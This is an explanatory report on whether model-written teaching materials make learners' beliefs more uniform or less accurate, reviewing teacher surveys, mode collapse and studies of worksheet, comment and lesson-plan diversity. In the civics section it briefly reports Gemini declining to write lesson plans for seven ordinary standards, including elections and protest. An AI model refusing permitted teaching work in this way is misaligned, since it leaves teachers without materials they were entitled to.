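# Whether model-written teaching materials homogenize or distort what learners come to believe

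## The question, its terms and the argument behind the worry

Model-written teaching materials are texts, tasks and feedback for learners whose wording comes mainly from a large language model, even if a teacher edited it. They include worksheets, reading passages, quizzes, lesson plans, explanations and comments on pupils' work. Hardly any existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Three years later, a majority of American teachers had used some kind of AI for their work, and pupils were asking chatbots their homework questions. One worry is that learners who study from the same few models will come to think more alike. Another is that they will believe things that are less accurate, or more one-sided, than they would have believed without the models.

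A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Its developers adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of human writing, then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. When a teacher asks for a worksheet on photosynthesis for twelve-year-olds, the program chooses a likely first word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the worksheet is complete. It looks nothing up unless the toolmaker has added a search step. Both worries arise partly from this procedure, because a likely wording can be false, and teachers in different towns who type similar requests into the same model draw on much the same probabilities.

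Some teachers use a model through a product built for schools. One such product is MagicSchool, a platform of AI tools for teachers. The two tools its highly active users use most are a general assistant and a rewriter that changes a text's length and reading level, according to Stanford SCALE's *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*. A teacher can give the rewriter a passage that a person wrote and get back one that a model wrote, so a single handout may well contain both kinds of text.

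It matters a good deal whether a teacher or a pupil sees the output first. A teacher-facing tool produces a draft that the teacher can correct, discard or hand out unchanged. A student-facing tool, such as a chatbot tutor or a generator of practice passages, shows its text to the pupil without anyone checking it first. EdReports, an American organization that reviews school curricula, draws this distinction in its market scan *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), which relied on the public claims of ten publishers and education-technology companies and tested no products. All ten companies advertised some version of a "human in the loop", but EdReports could not establish that all of them had built in a check. Schools vet tutoring and writing-support tools least often, because pupils tend to use them free of charge or through a family purchase.

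### Two outcomes that can come apart

Homogenization is a loss of variety, either in the materials, as worksheets become more alike, or in what learners believe. Pupils can take different things from the same worksheet, so identical materials do not guarantee identical beliefs. Distortion is a shift in learners' average belief away from the truth or, on a contested question, away from a fair account of the dispute.

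Suppose a teacher asks five pupils what percentage of the air is oxygen. Before the lesson, their guesses are scattered but happen to center on the right answer, about 21. The table shows three lessons that could follow.

| | The five answers | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 5, 13, 21, 29, 37 | 21 | 32 |
| A worksheet gives the correct figure and everyone accepts it | 21, 21, 21, 21, 21 | 21 | 0 |
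| A worksheet gives no figure but dwells on oxygen as if it were most of the air | 25, 33, 41, 49, 57 | 41 | 32 |
| A worksheet gives a wrong figure and everyone accepts it | 41, 41, 41, 41, 41 | 41 | 0 |

The correct worksheet homogenizes the class completely and distorts nothing. This is ordinary successful teaching, and anyone who counts every fall in spread as damage will have to count most science lessons. The worksheet with the misleading emphasis distorts without homogenizing: the pupils disagree exactly as much as before, around the wrong number. Only the worksheet with the wrong figure does both, and it leaves the class without a single pupil whose answer might prompt the others to check. (An average can also hide harm. If two pupils had moved to 1 and two to 41, the average would still be 21 with four of the five badly wrong, so a careful study looks at individual answers too.)

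Contested questions are harder. Whether the United States was right to drop atomic bombs on Japan in 1945 has no answer that a teacher can mark as correct, and a fair account gives the main positions with the best reasons for each. If a class that began divided all drifts to the same middling view, the average has not moved, so the change does not count as distortion, but something may still have been lost. How bad that is depends on whether the pupils converged after hearing the other side argued or because they never encountered it.

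### The worry as an argument

The case for concern usually arrives as a single thought, that machines are teaching everyone the same thing. It is easier to test in parts:

1. Models write a growing share of the materials that learners use.
2. These materials are narrower in range than the ones they replace, or carry different errors and slants.
3. The materials reach learners little changed.
4. Learners come to believe what they read in them.
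5. The effects outlast the lesson and add up across classrooms and years.

Narrow materials would homogenize beliefs, and errors and slants would distort them, so one half of the worry could be right and the other wrong. A large long-run effect, though, requires all five premises to hold to a fair degree, because their sizes roughly multiply. For example, a slant might move a class by ten points on some scale if the pupils read only model-written text. If that text is a tenth of their reading, the slant moves them by about one point, or by about half a point if teachers also edit out half of the slant. Real learning won't be this linear, but the arithmetic shows why a striking result about the materials doesn't settle anything about beliefs.

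The right comparison throughout is between model-written material and the human-written material it displaces, which was never perfect. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, a report by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues for the research organization RAND, notes that in the 2014–15 school year 86% of American elementary teachers went at least once a week to Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace where teachers sell worksheets to one another. Many secondary teachers were drawing on Pinterest. The researchers thought this heavy use of online material "of unknown or dubious quality" was probably making instruction more varied, though they did not mean this as praise. Some teachers used the material well, while others used it haphazardly, in ways that taught pupils little.

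If a model displaces that sort of worksheet, some of the variety lost is the difference between good and bad materials. If it displaces a textbook that every school in a district used, variety could increase, since each teacher now gets a slightly different text. It is unclear which happens more often, because the main usage surveys cover what teachers do with AI but not what they used before.

### How much of the material models write

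The most quoted number is the share of teachers who have used AI at all. In the United States, this share rose quickly and then stopped rising. Kaufman and colleagues put it at a quarter for 2023–24, based on a survey of 9,126 teachers of English, mathematics and science. RAND's figure for the following year, which EdReports cites, was more than half. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a study with the Walton Family Foundation, reports 60% for 2024–25, and *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) gives Gallup's figure for 2025–26 as 59%. The trade paper Education Week found a similar pattern, with 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*), and no real change in the year since (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

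The two Gallup samples differ somewhat. Ash explains in *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* that the earlier one was 2,232 public-school teachers from RAND's panel. Utecht (2026) reports in *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* that the later one was 1,952 "K-12 educators" from Gallup's own panel. "Flat" is a fair reading, and a one-point fall is not worth interpreting.

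These figures are weak evidence about who writes the worksheets, because the survey questions are so broad. In 2025 Gallup asked about "any AI tools, like chatbots, adaptive learning systems, or other interactive AI platforms". A teacher could answer yes after trying ChatGPT once, or because the class practices fractions on a program that only adjusts the difficulty. RAND's 2024 definition included Khan Academy and Amazon's Alexa.

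Gallup's questions about particular tasks come closer to measuring how many teachers use AI to make materials. In spring 2025, 37% of teachers used AI at least once a month to prepare to teach, 33% to make worksheets or activities, 28% to modify materials for pupils' needs and 25% to make assessments. Only 14% used it that often for one-on-one instruction. Six in ten teachers had "used AI" at that time, but only about one in three regularly used it to make worksheets.

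Later surveys use different questions about tasks. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered 545 American teachers in April and May 2026, with a margin of error of five points. Of these teachers, 62% had used AI for work, and 69% of those users had made study guides, quizzes or classroom materials with it, so about 43% of all the teachers had done this at least once. Ipsos also asked how many days in an average school week teachers used AI for planning, preparation or administration. Of the teachers, 44% said zero and 53% said at least one, though only 8% said all five.

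Compared with the 32% of teachers who told Gallup a year earlier that they used AI weekly for any task, this looks like a big rise in how often teachers use AI but hardly any rise in how many use it. Some of the rise in frequency is probably real, but some may come from the different survey questions. Gallup offered "monthly" as an answer, while Ipsos asked for a whole number of days from zero to five, so a teacher who uses a chatbot every other week may well have typed 1.

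Higher figures exist but deserve less weight. Kelly reports in *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* that TPT (formerly Teachers Pay Teachers) polled 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff around the world, and 80% had used generative AI. That total includes 22% who had tried it once or twice. The most common use was creating instructional resources, at 44%. TPT also found that 93% did not think AI alone could meet their needs or replace the resources they make or buy. TPT sells such resources, so it has a commercial interest in that finding, though the 40% who called AI a starting point sound much like teachers elsewhere.

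None of these surveys measures how much of what pupils read is model-written. The closest evidence comes from England, where the polling app Teacher Tapp surveyed between 8,000 and 10,000 teachers in November and December 2025. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports that 12% had never used AI for schoolwork and that 54% of users had planned lessons with it. But when asked about their most recent lesson, only 14% of teachers said they had used AI to plan it, 13% in part and 1% completely.

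Asking teachers about their last lesson is a rough way to sample lessons, and it suggests that about one in seven was planned at least partly by a model. If a model wrote half the wording in the partly planned lessons (a guess, and probably a generous one), then models were writing 7 or 8% of what English teachers put in front of their classes at the end of 2025. The share could be higher by now. The estimate leaves out worksheets that teachers generated separately from the plan, and everything that pupils read without a teacher.

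That last part is growing faster. In RAND's youth panel, the share of American middle school, high school and college students who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, with most of the increase among the younger students, according to eSchool News' *AI for homework* (2026). Schwartz's *More Kids Are Learning to Read on AI-Generated Text* (2026) describes how some teachers use AI to generate "decodable" passages for children learning to read, which are short texts built from the letter patterns a class has just learned. New York City, by contrast, has suspended student-facing AI up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, Utecht notes, with no matching limit announced for teachers.

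So the first premise holds in a modest form. Models write a minority of what teachers hand out. That share grew quickly until 2025, and further growth in the United States depends mostly on heavier use by the same teachers, on publishers who add AI features to existing textbooks and on pupils. Homogenization also depends on how many different models produce this text, and the evidence on that is thin. Wespieser found that most teachers in England rely on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The vendors of many school products in the EdReports scan do not disclose which model their product runs on, so a district that buys three brands may be getting the same model in all of them.

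The surveys offer only hints about whether pupils receive the text as the model wrote it. In February 2026 Gallup asked 2,069 public-school teachers what guidance their administrators had given them on ten uses of AI. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report that 18% had formal guidance on at least one use, 48% had only informal guidance, such as a conversation, and 34% had none. For tutoring and other one-on-one instruction, 69% had no guidance. Among teachers with guidance on making worksheets or assignments, 54% said it encouraged them to use AI. Many teachers without a policy surely still read every line of the text before using it, but none of these surveys included a question about how much of the model's wording teachers changed.

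## How varied model-written materials are

Part of the argument's second premise is that model-written materials are less varied than the ones they replace. Researchers have strong evidence that models repeat themselves, but much weaker evidence that classrooms end up with less variety than before, mostly because few studies compare a model's output with what the same class would otherwise have read.

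### Why models give typical answers

Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models for a proof ten times over, the models gave only Euclid's. The researchers also asked for a text about a famous physicist. Over 100 samples the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Repetition of this kind goes by the name of mode collapse, a model's habit of giving its few most typical answers far more often than people give them. (Strictly, the physicists are an example only if people would have spread their answers more widely, and people are fond of Einstein too.)

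Training on ordinary text explains part of the habit. Euclid's proof is in a great many books, so a program that learns to predict text will give it a high probability. But a model that copied the frequencies in its training text would sometimes produce the rarer proofs. A later stage of training makes them rarer still. Developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model toward the kind of answer that people choose. Raters tend to choose familiar wording, which researchers call typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they favor answers that an untuned model gives a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

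A little algebra shows why a mild taste for the familiar can have a large effect. In the standard method, the model earns a reward for answers that raters like and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. Write p(y) for the starting probability of answer y, β for the strength of the penalty and α for the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. If the reward includes a term α log p(y), then among equally good answers the best policy for the model gives each one a probability proportional to

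p(y)^(1 + α/β).

Suppose a worksheet could open in three equally good ways, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The third opening is now a quarter as likely as it was, even though no rater objected to it.

Experiments mostly support this account. In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that training on human preferences reduced the variety of a model's answers compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts this result and a later one by Liu, who found that variety was lost during preference training rather than fine-tuning. After preference training, for 40 to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA, all of the model's answers to a question had the same meaning. Many of these questions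 have a right answer, so some of this convergence is welcome. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that others attribute more of the loss to fine-tuning itself. Mode collapse is a strong tendency, but in some experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* the model's answers were more varied than the human data.

Mode collapse would matter less if each model collapsed onto different answers, since schools use several models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, with 50 answers per model to each request. It measured the answers' embedding similarity, which is the average closeness in meaning between pairs of texts. A program computes this by turning each text into a long list of numbers, and a score of 1 means it detects no difference between two texts. In 79%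 of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

Those figures make the answers look more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the answers of 43 of the models and found that two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when their ideas are plainly different, because they share a topic, a rough length and a style. Between 20 and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request in the original analysis. A real effect remains, but it is smaller than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

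No one collected human answers to the same requests either. In a fresh test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, so this figure alone doesn't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them.

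### Math problems and essay comments

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compares school materials written by models with ones written by people. The human materials were 1,477 practice problems from Illustrative Mathematics, an open-source American curriculum, and 3,021 comments that 61 experienced English teachers wrote on 448 student essays. The math problems came from 20 units, ranging from sixth grade to second-year algebra. For math, the researchers gave each of six models a summary of the unit and asked for one practice problem. For writing, they gave each model the assignment and a student's essay and asked for comments tied to particular passages. They repeated the requests and removed anything unsolvable, inaccurate or off topic from both the model and human work.

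They used embedding similarity and Self-BLEU, the average overlap in word sequences between pairs of texts in a set, where a higher score means the texts are more alike. Because a model can make two worksheet problems look different on both measures by changing the names and numbers, the researchers computed everything twice, the second time after masking such details. One human problem begins "Jada has a sleeping bag that is rated for 30 degrees F." After masking, it begins "[text variable] has a sleeping bag that is rated for [whole number] degrees F." In the rest of the problem, which asks for an inequality describing when she will stay warm, only her name is masked. In the essay comments, the masks cover words quoted from the student and any replacement wording.

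The table gives the scores for plain requests, with the masked scores in parentheses.

| Writer | Math, Self-BLEU | Math, embedding similarity | Comments, Self-BLEU | Comments, embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.39 (0.60) | 0.35 (0.48) | 0.27 (0.32) | 0.25 (0.26) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 (0.88) | 0.65 (0.69) | 0.46 (0.53) | 0.37 (0.41) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.80 (0.85) | 0.54 (0.60) | 0.48 (0.55) | 0.31 (0.38) |
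| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 (0.90) | 0.66 (0.73) | 0.54 (0.62) | 0.34 (0.39) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.68 (0.75) | 0.49 (0.56) | 0.39 (0.58) | 0.32 (0.41) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 (0.83) | 0.53 (0.65) | 0.50 (0.59) | 0.37 (0.41) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.93 (0.94) | 0.74 (0.77) | 0.50 (0.65) | 0.31 (0.39) |

Every model's output is more uniform than the human work on every measure. Without masking, the models' Self-BLEU is 73–136% higher than the human score for math problems and 45–98% higher for essay comments. Much of the variety in the human math problems comes from names and numbers, and masking these reduces the Self-BLEU gap to 25–56%. For essay comments, masking widens the gap in embedding similarity from 27–50% to 48–59%, because the models' comments had seemed more varied than they were by quoting different parts of different essays.

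For teaching, the type of task probably matters more than its wording. Tan and colleagues sorted the math problems into nine types with the help of another model, whose labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Calculation problems made up about 49% of the human set and 81% of the models' output. Together, calculations and routine graphs, tables or equations accounted for about 96% of the models' output. Finding the flaw in someone's reasoning and matching different representations of the same relationship each accounted for less than 1%.

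The models' essay comments differed from the teachers' in a similar way. Of the models' comments, 73% asked for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, compared with 48% of the teachers'. Another 28% simply asked the student to write more, compared with 18% of the teachers'. The models supplied the correction in 56% of their comments, and the teachers in 25%. Few of the teachers' comments were questions that left the student something to think about, and even fewer of the models' were.

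The human-written materials were already unbalanced, and models exaggerated the imbalance. Half of the math problems written by people were calculations, even in a curriculum with a good reputation, and nearly half of the teachers' comments asked for mechanical fixes.

### Asking for more variety

An obvious objection is that each request was independent. A model that writes one problem at a time cannot avoid repeating problems it wrote in other conversations, whereas a curriculum author can check earlier problems. Tan and colleagues tried two kinds of request that address this. In verbalized sampling, the model writes 20 possible answers at once and estimates the probability of each. In negatively correlated sampling, it is asked to write 20 answers that differ from one another, in this case by reflecting different instructional values. Both methods rely on the fact that a typical list of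 20 problems contains a variety of problems rather than 20 copies of the most typical one.

This greatly improved the scores of the two leading commercial models. Gemini's masked math problems had an embedding similarity of 0.46 to 0.48, compared with 0.48 for the human set, and a Self-BLEU of 0.60 to 0.62, compared with 0.60. By these measures, they were as varied as the curriculum's. GPT-5.2 improved but stayed above the human scores, and neither model matched the human scores on essay comments. (The paper's text says the two models' Self-BLEU remained 66% above the human level. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where their unmasked scores average about 30% above the human ones.) The small open models did badly. With verbalized sampling, the Self-BLEU of Llama 3.1 8B in math rose from 0.77 to 0.87.

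The kinds of task changed much less than the scores. Calculations fell from 81% of the math problems to 64%, still well above the 49% in human-written problems, while the shares of problems about analyzing reasoning, connecting representations and inventing problems hardly changed. Vocabulary did grow. Problems that ask pupils to interpret something used 91% more distinct words than before, but there were still very few of them.

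A unit on positive and negative numbers illustrates the gap, though it is among the units where the gap was largest. Some of the human-written problems are about James Cameron's descent into the Marianas Trench and boats going up and down a river, and in another, students rewrite 3 + 2 = 5 as two other equations that express the same relationship. GPT-5.2, using verbalized sampling, wrote problems about a scuba diver and a cyclist, followed by six bare calculations such as (−7) + 12 and (−9)(−5).

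Other experiments have had similar results. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The answers' embeddings became much more spread out and the most common idea became somewhat less common, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not add much either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling worked about as well as asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse. A teacher who wants variety can therefore ask for a list, but will probably get more variety by naming the missing kinds of task, for example "write a problem in which a student has made a mistake".

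Tan and colleagues also retrained the two smallest models on half of the human material and tested them on the rest. They used two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the human texts. Direct preference optimization paired a human text with a model's text for the same request and trained the models to make the human one more probable. Neither method broadened the math problems, 96% of which still required a calculation or a routine construction. Fine-tuning did add questions to the essay comments, but too many, with 41.5% of comments containing one compared with 27% of the teachers' comments. Many of the questions were stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", and only about three-quarters of the comments were accurate and useful. The models had learned to sound like teachers but not to judge when a question would be useful. A large developer with more data might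 do better, so this is weak evidence about what training could achieve.

### Civics lesson plans

Math problems have little political or cultural content. For that, the most relevant study is by Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, who had ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot write lesson plans for the 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They made two requests for each standard, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan. This produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities. (Gemini declined to write plans for seven standards, including ones on elections and political protest.)

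The researchers classified each activity with Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from remembering through understanding and applying to analyzing, evaluating and creating. Remembering accounted for 45% of the activities, and the three lowest levels together for 90%. The plans also followed one template almost regardless of topic, with an introduction, several activities, a conclusion and an assessment. Gemini used the same idea in 15 plans, asking students to invent and analyze a hypothetical scenario.

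Asking for a highly interactive lesson changed the activities without making them more demanding. In Gemini's plans, the share of remembering activities fell from 61% to 43%, but understanding and applying activities replaced them. The more demanding work was mostly in the optional extension activities. In Gemini's plans, 85% of these reached the upper three levels, compared with 9% of activities for class time.

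Many of the remembering activities were presentations by the teacher. The lessons favored having the teacher explain while the class listens, and favoring one style of teaching like this is sometimes called pedagogic bias. The count somewhat exaggerates the bias, because almost any lesson plan, whoever writes it, includes a warm-up and some explanation, and the study counted a two-minute icebreaker and a long debate as one activity each.

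The plans were also narrow in content. Trust and colleagues found that 94% of the activities included nothing specific about the histories of women, racial minorities, disabled people and other groups that older curricula tended to leave out. Nearly all the rest added this content to a standard account, and only one activity met the researchers' criteria for going further than that. Plans on civil rights after the Civil War covered the constitutional amendments but left out Frederick Douglass and Ida B. Wells.

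These numbers are striking, but the researchers did not classify human lesson plans in the same way, so there is no comparison. Human-written materials are not obviously better. The researchers' review of earlier work describes civics materials on Teachers Pay Teachers that dwell on flags and the Liberty Bell while ignoring marginalized groups, and it cites a study in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of Bloom's taxonomy. The models also date from 2024. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that newer models still default to routine tasks, but they don't show how often a current model would leave out Douglass.

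The study is more useful as evidence of how teachers ask models for materials. Before choosing their own requests, the researchers informally surveyed ten local history teachers. Most wrote something broad, like "a one-day lesson on this topic for ninth grade". Three added requirements such as primary sources, and only two said they would ask the model to revise its first answer. Ten teachers from one area in 2024 are a small sample, but their answers suggest that the plain requests in both studies are fairly realistic.

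### Narrower than what?

Illustrative Mathematics is a demanding standard of comparison. Its writers designed the problems as a set to follow particular lessons, and had good reason to avoid repetition. The models were given a summary of the whole unit and told to limit each problem to one main activity, with no series of distinct subproblems, even though several of the published human examples have them. That restriction probably led the models to write more short calculations. The essay comments are a fairer test, since 61 teachers wrote them without coordinating. But a pupil usually hears from one teacher at a time, whose comments surely vary less than those of 61 teachers combined.

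Having the model generate 20 items together partly answers this objection, because it gives the model the same chance to avoid repetition that a curriculum author has. For Gemini's math problems, this removed nearly all of the difference in wording and meaning, but not the surplus of calculations. The design of the comparison therefore probably explains much of the gap in similarity scores and less of the gap in the kinds of task.

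Whether classes become more alike also depends on what the model replaces. If 100 classes switch from Illustrative Mathematics to worksheets that each teacher requests from a model, variety within each class falls because pupils get more calculation and less analysis. Variety between classes rises slightly because their examples and numbers differ. If the teachers had been writing their own worksheets, both kinds of variety would probably fall. Repeated independent requests to a model are a good imitation of 100 teachers who ask for the same thing without talking to one another, though they seem unfair as a test of how well the model can write one worksheet.

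*Separation of Church and State Curricula?* (Adukia and Harrison, 2026) analyzed 261 American third- and fifth-grade textbooks in reading, science and social studies from 1980 to 2022. It compared books from Texas, California and three conservative Christian publishers that many religious schools and homeschooling families use. Although Texas and California have a reputation for opposite politics, their books were much closer to each other than either state's were to the religious ones, and some pairs were almost identical. The differences between the two states were not statistically significant, even on contested topics such as slavery and immigration.

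The explanation is mostly economic. Large publishers write a national edition first and adapt it for a state only when the expected sales cover the cost. In any given year, 60 to 80% of the books that Texas adopted, and 90 to 100% of California's, came from publishers that both states had used at some point. Adukia and Harrison also found signs that when one state revised its content standards, textbooks in other states changed too. American schools therefore already relied on a few widely used human sources before models began writing teaching materials.

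The content of these books was also narrow. George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin were among the most frequently mentioned people in all three collections, and 83 to 92% of the famous people in the books were White. Leaving Ida B. Wells out of a civics plan therefore seems less peculiar to language models, although the two studies measured different things.

A shared model could remove the variety that the religious books now bring to the market. Religious values appeared on about 16% of their social studies pages, compared with 6% in the California books and 3% in the Texas books, and only the religious books discussed creationism. If teachers in religious and public schools sent similar requests to the same model, their materials would probably become more alike. But a teacher in a religious school can also ask the model, at no extra cost, for a Christian treatment of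 the topic that a publisher of national editions would never have found worth printing.

### Variety of claims

Most of the evidence so far concerns the variety of tasks, but for learners' beliefs, the claims in the materials matter more. A class can do many kinds of task and still see only one point of view. Ten kinds of exercise on the causes of the First World War may all be built on the same explanation, while a plain comprehension worksheet can present three rival ones. Too many calculation problems may be bad for pupils' mathematics, but they do not narrow pupils' opinions about anything outside mathematics.

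Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this directly. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as free speech and the Berlin Wall, to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Software split the answers into about 70 million separate claims and grouped those with the same meaning. For each topic, the researchers then calculated the effective number of claims. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different claims, this number is

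exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four claims that appear equally often give a score of 4. If one claim makes up 85% and the other three 5% each, the score falls to about 1.8, because a reader will mostly see the same claim.

In most model families, newer versions made more varied claims than older ones, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. But every model scored below a simple baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic's name. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 2,621 effective claims, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. The true gap was probably larger, because the method tends to understate the variety of the web pages. But it may have narrowed since, given the trend toward more varied claims and the newer models that schools now use.

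Letting a model search the web before answering raised the average model's score by about 660, from a base of 940. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text. This suggests that schools may get more variety from a tool that draws on a good range of sources than from a more powerful model.

The comparison uses forty web pages, but a class would more often read a textbook chapter or one downloaded worksheet. Nobody seems to have compared the number of claims in model-written handouts with the number in the specific materials they replaced. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, so a model could raise it by making things up. A hundred extra details about the Berlin Wall would raise it too, without adding a new view of why the wall fell.

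Wright and colleagues came closer to measuring viewpoints when they matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none did they reflect the local articles significantly more. The requests were all in English, so a teacher who writes in another language might get a different balance. But an English-speaking class that uses a model to study another country will tend to get the account that English speakers already give of it, as it very likely did from its textbook.

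## Whether learners taught from the same model come to think alike

Two pupils can read the same worksheet and come away with different beliefs because each weighs it against what they already think. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people gave their stance on a topic, read a few comments about it and gave their stance again. Many kept the same stance, and people often disagreed about which comments were convincing. Language models playing different people changed their stance more often and agreed more about which comments were convincing, so an experiment on simulated pupils would probably exaggerate the effect of shared materials.

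Other people also influence what pupils come to believe from a text. A teacher can change a handout before the class sees it, and a pupil who misreads a passage may hear a better reading from a classmate. Neither happens when a pupil does homework alone with a chatbot.

### When a shared source matters most

Suppose each pupil ends up with a weighted average of a prior belief and the figure that a source gives:

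final belief = (1 − w) × prior belief + w × source's figure.

The weight w is 0 for a pupil who ignores the source and 1 for a pupil who accepts it completely. If prior beliefs have variance P across pupils, the sources' figures have variance S, and the two are unrelated, then the variance of the final beliefs is

(1 − w)²P + w²S.

When one model that gives everyone the same answer replaces many different sources, S falls to zero and the second term disappears. The effect on final beliefs depends on w, the weight pupils give the source. Suppose prior beliefs and sources both have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 10 points. With a weight of 0.3, switching to a single source lowers the standard deviation of pupils' final beliefs only from 7.6 to 7.0. With a weight of 0.8, it falls from 8.2 to 2.0. Sharing a source should therefore matter most for topics like gene editing,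 where pupils know little and have no reason to doubt what they read, and least where they already have firm views.

The effect also depends on what the pupils used before. Where schools already shared a textbook, S was zero, so switching to a model cannot lower it. The worrying case is pupils who used to piece their answers together from different websites, books and relatives and who now all ask one chatbot. Wright and colleagues found more varied claims in 40 web pages than in any model's answers, so S probably falls for these pupils.

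People may give more weight to the parts of a text they like. The formula leaves out this effect, which could reverse the result. A balanced passage on nuclear power might give supporters and opponents two new reasons each for the view they already held, and the class would then be further apart after reading the same page.

### Advice written from a summary

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the experiments that come closest to the worrying case, in which learners taught from the same model come to think alike. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), they report seven experiments with 10,462 participants, who learned about an everyday topic from either a language model's summary or a set of web links and then wrote advice about it for someone else.

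In the first experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, read up on it with either ChatGPT or Google, and wrote advice for the friend. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, and said they had learned fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter, less original and more similar from person to person.

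The likeness has two obvious explanations. People who search the web open different pages, so they may have learned different facts. Or putting an answer together from several pages may lead people to different answers even when the facts are the same. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, removed the first explanation. Everyone typed the same query and got the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI Overview, so both groups saw the same brand. The differences also appeared when the researchers added live web links to the summaries.

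Hedrih reports the results of these experiments together and gives the direction of the effects but not their size. If the similarity persisted when everyone had the same facts, as that account implies, some of it comes from reading a finished summary. In a classroom, for example, a history teacher who once handed out four short sources on the causes of a war might now ask a model to condense them into a page. Even if the page leaves out nothing important, the pupils no longer have to decide how the sources fit together, which is one of the things they could have differed on.

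Textbook chapters and encyclopedia articles are also finished summaries. Melumad and Yun compared a language model's summary with a set of links, but not with a summary written by a person. Their experiments therefore give little reason to expect that replacing a textbook page with a model-written one would change how alike pupils' answers are.

The advice is also an imperfect guide to what people believed. People who write only three tips about a vegetable garden will probably all mention sun, water and soil. The unusual points come later in a longer answer. Short, low-effort texts can therefore look alike even if their writers know quite different things, and Hedrih notes that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. The uniform advice may also have had little influence on other people. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower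 Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who did not know where the advice came from found the summary users' advice less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

### Essays with AI, and a week later without it

Writing is even weaker evidence of belief when a model produces part of it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared the structure of 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the Electoral College with three model rewrites of each and a set of essays the model wrote alone, 6,875 essays in all. Rewriting removed 70 to 78% of the variance in cohesion, which is how an essay's parts link together. But the range of perspectives in the essays grew. When the prompt included specific instructions, such as adding counterarguments, the depth of argument also became more varied.

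These results are about texts, despite the word "thinking" in the title. The students who wrote the originals took no part in the rewriting, and their views on the Electoral College presumably didn't change. The researchers also used a model, GPT-5, to extract the structural features, and people might count perspectives differently. Still, the study is a useful warning to teachers against concluding from thirty smoothly connected essays that their students have come to think alike.

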